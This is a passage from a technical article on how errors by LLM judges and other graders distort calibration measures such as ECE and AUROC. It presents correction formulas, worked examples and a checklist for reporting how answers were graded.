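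The judge's instructions also affect its grades. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried two prompts. With the first, from Farquhar and colleagues, the judge decides whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected answer. With the second, the judge is given the references as examples and decides whether the proposed answer is correct, so it may use its own knowledge. It can then accept "cortisol" in the last row of the table, but it may also accept a wrong answer if its own knowledge is wrong.

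They tested the prompts on COLLIE, whose tasks include writing a text that satisfies given constraints. Many different texts can satisfy the same constraints, and a program can check each one exactly. Only the largest judge models, and only with the second prompt, ranked uncertainty methods in roughly the same order as the program did. Otherwise, judges tended to reject valid texts that differed from the reference.

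Short questions with several correct answers raise the same difficulty, and an incomplete reference can hide the calibration error completely. A model that divides its answers evenly between two correct meanings has an agreement of 0.5. When the references list both meanings, its ECE is about 0.5, as before. But if each reference lists only one, a judge that may only compare answers with the reference passes half of them. Measured accuracy is then 0.5 and the ECE is zero, so agreement looks perfectly calibrated.

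### How two error rates distort ECE

A simple model of a grader needs only two numbers. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers that it passes and $t$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy $p$ is

$$p = s\,a + (1-t)(1-a)$$

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass by mistake.

Take a judge with $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.90$, and a perfectly calibrated model with half its answers at confidence 0.8 and half at 0.2.

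| Confidence | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27 | 0.07 |

The measured ECE is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.07 = 0.045$, although the true ECE is zero. The model looks slightly overconfident at 0.8 confidence and underconfident at 0.2.

The gap is larger in the lower bin because most answers there are wrong, and this judge misgrades wrong answers more often than correct ones. Its two kinds of error cancel only when true accuracy is $(1-t)/(2-s-t)$, which is 0.67 here. Measured accuracy is too high below that point and too low above it.

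The distortion can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. If a model states a confidence of 0.27 on answers that are right 20% of the time, this judge makes it look perfectly calibrated.

### Working back to the true accuracy

We can solve the equation for $a$:

$$a = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

For the two bins, this gives $(0.78 - 0.10)/0.85 = 0.8$ and $(0.27 - 0.10)/0.85 = 0.2$, and the ECE returns to zero.

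Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. They estimate $s$ and $t$ from answers that both people and the judge have graded, and they derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. If people grade $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, and the judge grades $n$ others, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

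$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{a^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Having the judge grade more answers increases $n$, which shrinks only the first term. Reducing the uncertainty about the judge requires more human grading.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human grades. The usual 95% intervals around the raw accuracy almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

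Unlike many alternatives, the method works even when the human-graded answers and the answers under test differ in accuracy. It requires only that the judge have the same $s$ and $t$ on both sets.

### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when this requirement fails or the judge is poor. The denominator, $J = s + t - 1$, is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in $p$, and the effect grows as $J$ shrinks. With $J = 0.85$, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.012, but with $J = 0.09$ it becomes 0.11.

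His clearest example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true accuracies of two models are known from the option letters they chose. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right option. For Gemma 3 12B, $s$ was 0.75 and $t$ was 0.35, so $J$ was only 0.09. For Qwen 2.5 7B, $s$ was 0.99 and $t$ was 0.40, so $J$ was 0.38.

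| Estimate | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Judge's raw grades | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Corrected, Qwen's rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |
| Corrected, each model's own rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 |
| PPI++ | 0.806 | 0.665 | +0.142 |

*The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match the other columns exactly.*

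Using Qwen's rates for both models made the comparison much worse than leaving the grades uncorrected. The 95% interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.493 to −0.194, which excludes zero and puts the wrong model ahead. With each model's own rates, the interval ran from −0.635 to 0.528, too wide to show which model was ahead.

PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, starts from the accuracy in the human-graded sample, $\bar{y}$, and uses the judge only to adjust it:

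$$\hat{a} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the test answers and on the human-graded sample. The weight $\lambda$ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm, but PPI++ needs human grades for every model. On biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval (0.090 to 0.195) did not contain the true value.

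These judges had a harder task than most judges of short answers, because Fiedler's instructions to them mention no reference answer. He also counts it as an error when a judge rejects an answer that has the right letter but poor reasoning. Both choices probably lower $J$, so the biology results show how badly the correction can fail, not how it usually performs on TriviaQA.

On the mathematics questions, correcting both models with Qwen's rates gave a misleading result even though the difference in $J$ between them was small enough to be chance. The corrected difference was −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero, while the true difference was +0.003. Fiedler therefore treats $J$ and its variation between models as warning signs, and doesn't give a value at which the correction becomes safe.

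### Why each confidence bin needs its own rates

Fiedler's analysis of borrowed rates also applies to ECE. If we correct a group of answers with rates $s'$ and $t'$ when its own rates are $s$ and $t$, the corrected accuracy is off by

$$\frac{a\,(s - s') - (1-a)(t - t')}{s' + t' - 1}$$

Fiedler derived this for two models, but it applies equally to two confidence bins. If all bins share one pair of rates, the correction for each bin depends partly on grading errors in the others.

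A judge may well be less accurate on low-confidence answers, for example when their wording is unusual. Suppose $s$ is 0.99 at confidence 0.8 but only 0.80 at confidence 0.2, while $t$ is 0.90 in both bins. The model is again perfectly calibrated, and the bins are equal in size. Four fifths of the correct answers are in the upper bin, so the overall $s$ is $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.952$, almost the same as before.

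| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Corrected with overall rates | Corrected with the bin's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.164 | 0.200 |
| ECE | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.000 |

The overall correction gives exactly the right average accuracy, 0.5, but raises the ECE from 0.026 to 0.036. A correction that works for an accuracy leaderboard can therefore make measured calibration worse.

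Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses. The same method works for confidence bins, though their paper doesn't discuss ECE.

The correction requires more grading by hand. If people grade 100 random answers in each of the two bins and the earlier judge ($s = 0.95$, $t = 0.90$) grades an unlimited number, the variance formula gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of 0.034 in the lower bin and 0.028 in the upper one. This noise doesn't cancel across bins because ECE adds up absolute gaps. A perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.025 on average after correction, compared with 0.045 before.

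The 100 human grades alone would give a standard error of 0.040 in each bin, so the judge helps only a little. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer, none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone. If $s$ and $t$ are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the judge to help at all. With ten bins, a study would need about 1,000 human grades to match this precision, so grading a smaller test set entirely by hand may be simpler.

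### When grading errors and confidence share a cause

Grading errors do less damage to AUROC when they don't depend on confidence. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers graded correct that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share of those graded wrong that are really right. If errors are otherwise random, the analysis by Santilli and colleagues reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

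This moves every method's score towards 0.5 but doesn't change the order of the methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the special case in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, which applies when half the answers are correct and the grader flips grades at random.

Random grading errors move measured AUROC closer to 0.5, and the effect is larger for more accurate models. Suppose a grader flips 5% of grades at random and the true AUROC is 0.80. If half the answers are right, the measured AUROC is 0.77. If 90% are right, it is 0.70, because about a third of the answers graded wrong are actually correct. The large gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the TriviaQA regrading fits this pattern.

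Grading errors that depend on confidence are a bigger problem because they favour some methods over others. Answer length is the best-documented cause. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and so does its ROUGE-L score. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of $n$ words contains it, the score is $2/(n+1)$. With a threshold of 0.3, such an answer is marked wrong if it has more than five words.

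Suppose a useless confidence score depends only on length, and a word-overlap grader rejects 20 correct answers because they are long.

| Answers | Confidence | Really correct | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 0.7 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 long | 0.3 | 35 | 15 |

The true AUROC is 0.50 and the true ECE is 0.20. With the grader's labels, the AUROC is 0.70 and the ECE is zero. Grading errors therefore make a score with no information about correctness look well calibrated and fairly good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

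Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real data, but measured only AUROC. They tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty with four models of about seven billion parameters, on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, and changed only the grader. As a control, they included answer length as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with the real methods when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the grader was an LLM judge. The ranks of sequence probability and some other methods also changed greatly.

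They recommend LLM judges because the judges' verdicts depended little on answer length. A version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall also ignores length, but a response can pass it by listing several answers. For example, "insulin or glucagon" would pass because it contains every word of the reference "insulin".

But answer length can sometimes be a real clue to whether an answer is correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested length, reasoning that a model that doesn't know an answer tends to ramble. Even with grades from several LLM judges, length was among the three best methods in 31% of their tests, compared with 12.5% for plain semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues had asked every model for one brief sentence, which may have left little rambling to detect. So if a method's scores correlate with length, that is a reason to check the grader, but the method's good result may still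 be real.

LLM judges may share other biases with confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and estimate confidence. If a model has wrongly learned that glucagon lowers blood sugar, it may give that answer a high P(True) and then mark it correct when grading from its own knowledge.

### Using several judges

A researcher could pick, from the many graders available, the one that favours a preferred method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this would help that method.

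| Method | In the top three, average of several judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

*Share of tests on question answering. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.*

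They address this by grading the answers with several judges and prompts, computing the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

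Averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. If the reference answer is faulty, every judge that follows it makes the same mistake. TriviaQA's reference for "Which Canadian born actor played an Irishman in The Eagle Has Landed?" is "Sutherland", but the listed aliases are all for the Scottish county of that name, and none is "Donald Sutherland". Another reference is "(Wild) at", presumably a typo for "(Wild) cat".

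Disagreement between judges can help find faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. A person could check the references for the most disputed questions first. But when a reference leaves out a valid answer, the judges may all reject that answer and so not disagree.

The same averaging would work for ECE, with the same limit. If every judge is too strict, so is their average.

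### When a small manual check is enough

Many researchers use one judge and check a sample of its grades by hand. If they find one mistake in 100 grades, the 95% interval for the judge's error rate still runs from almost zero to 5.4%. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* checked 100 of GPT-5.4's TriviaQA grades and found five mistakes, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%.

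Grading errors can change ECE by at most the share of grades that are wrong. A judge that misgrades one answer in 100 is therefore accurate enough to support a claim that a model with a measured ECE of 0.35 is badly calibrated. It isn't accurate enough to show that an overconfident method with an ECE of 0.12 is worse than an underconfident one with 0.10, because a strict judge could raise the first figure by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01, which would account for the whole difference.

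A random sample may also contain too few wrong answers to test whether the judge catches them. If a model is 90% accurate, 100 answers include only about ten errors. Even if the judge marks all ten as wrong, its $t$ could still be as low as 0.74. A useful estimate of $t$ requires sampling extra answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those with low confidence, and the analysis must then allow for the uneven sampling.

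Finally, the person must decide whether the answer is true, not just whether it matches the reference. Otherwise they would miss correct answers that the reference omits.

### What a calibration report should state about its grader

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use LLM judges. It asks them to state whether the results are raw or corrected, how they estimated the judge's error rates, and which sources of uncertainty their intervals include. A study of calibration needs some further details:

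- Which answer it graded, and whether the confidence belongs to that same answer.
- The judge's model, version, temperature and full prompt, including whether it could accept a correct answer missing from the reference. If the grader uses word overlap, the report should give the threshold and the implementation instead.
- How many correct answers the questions have, and whether the references list them all. If they don't, results for questions with several answers belong in a separate table.
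- How many grades people checked, how they chose them, and whether they judged truth or only a match with the reference.
- The estimated $s$ and $t$ with their intervals, at least for high-confidence and low-confidence answers separately.
- ECE before and after any correction, with the average confidence and accuracy in each bin.
- Whether the judge also produced any of the answers or confidence scores, or grouped the samples by meaning.

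Publishing the model's answers, confidences and individual grades would let other researchers regrade the answers with a better judge or a corrected list of reference answers, without running the original model again.
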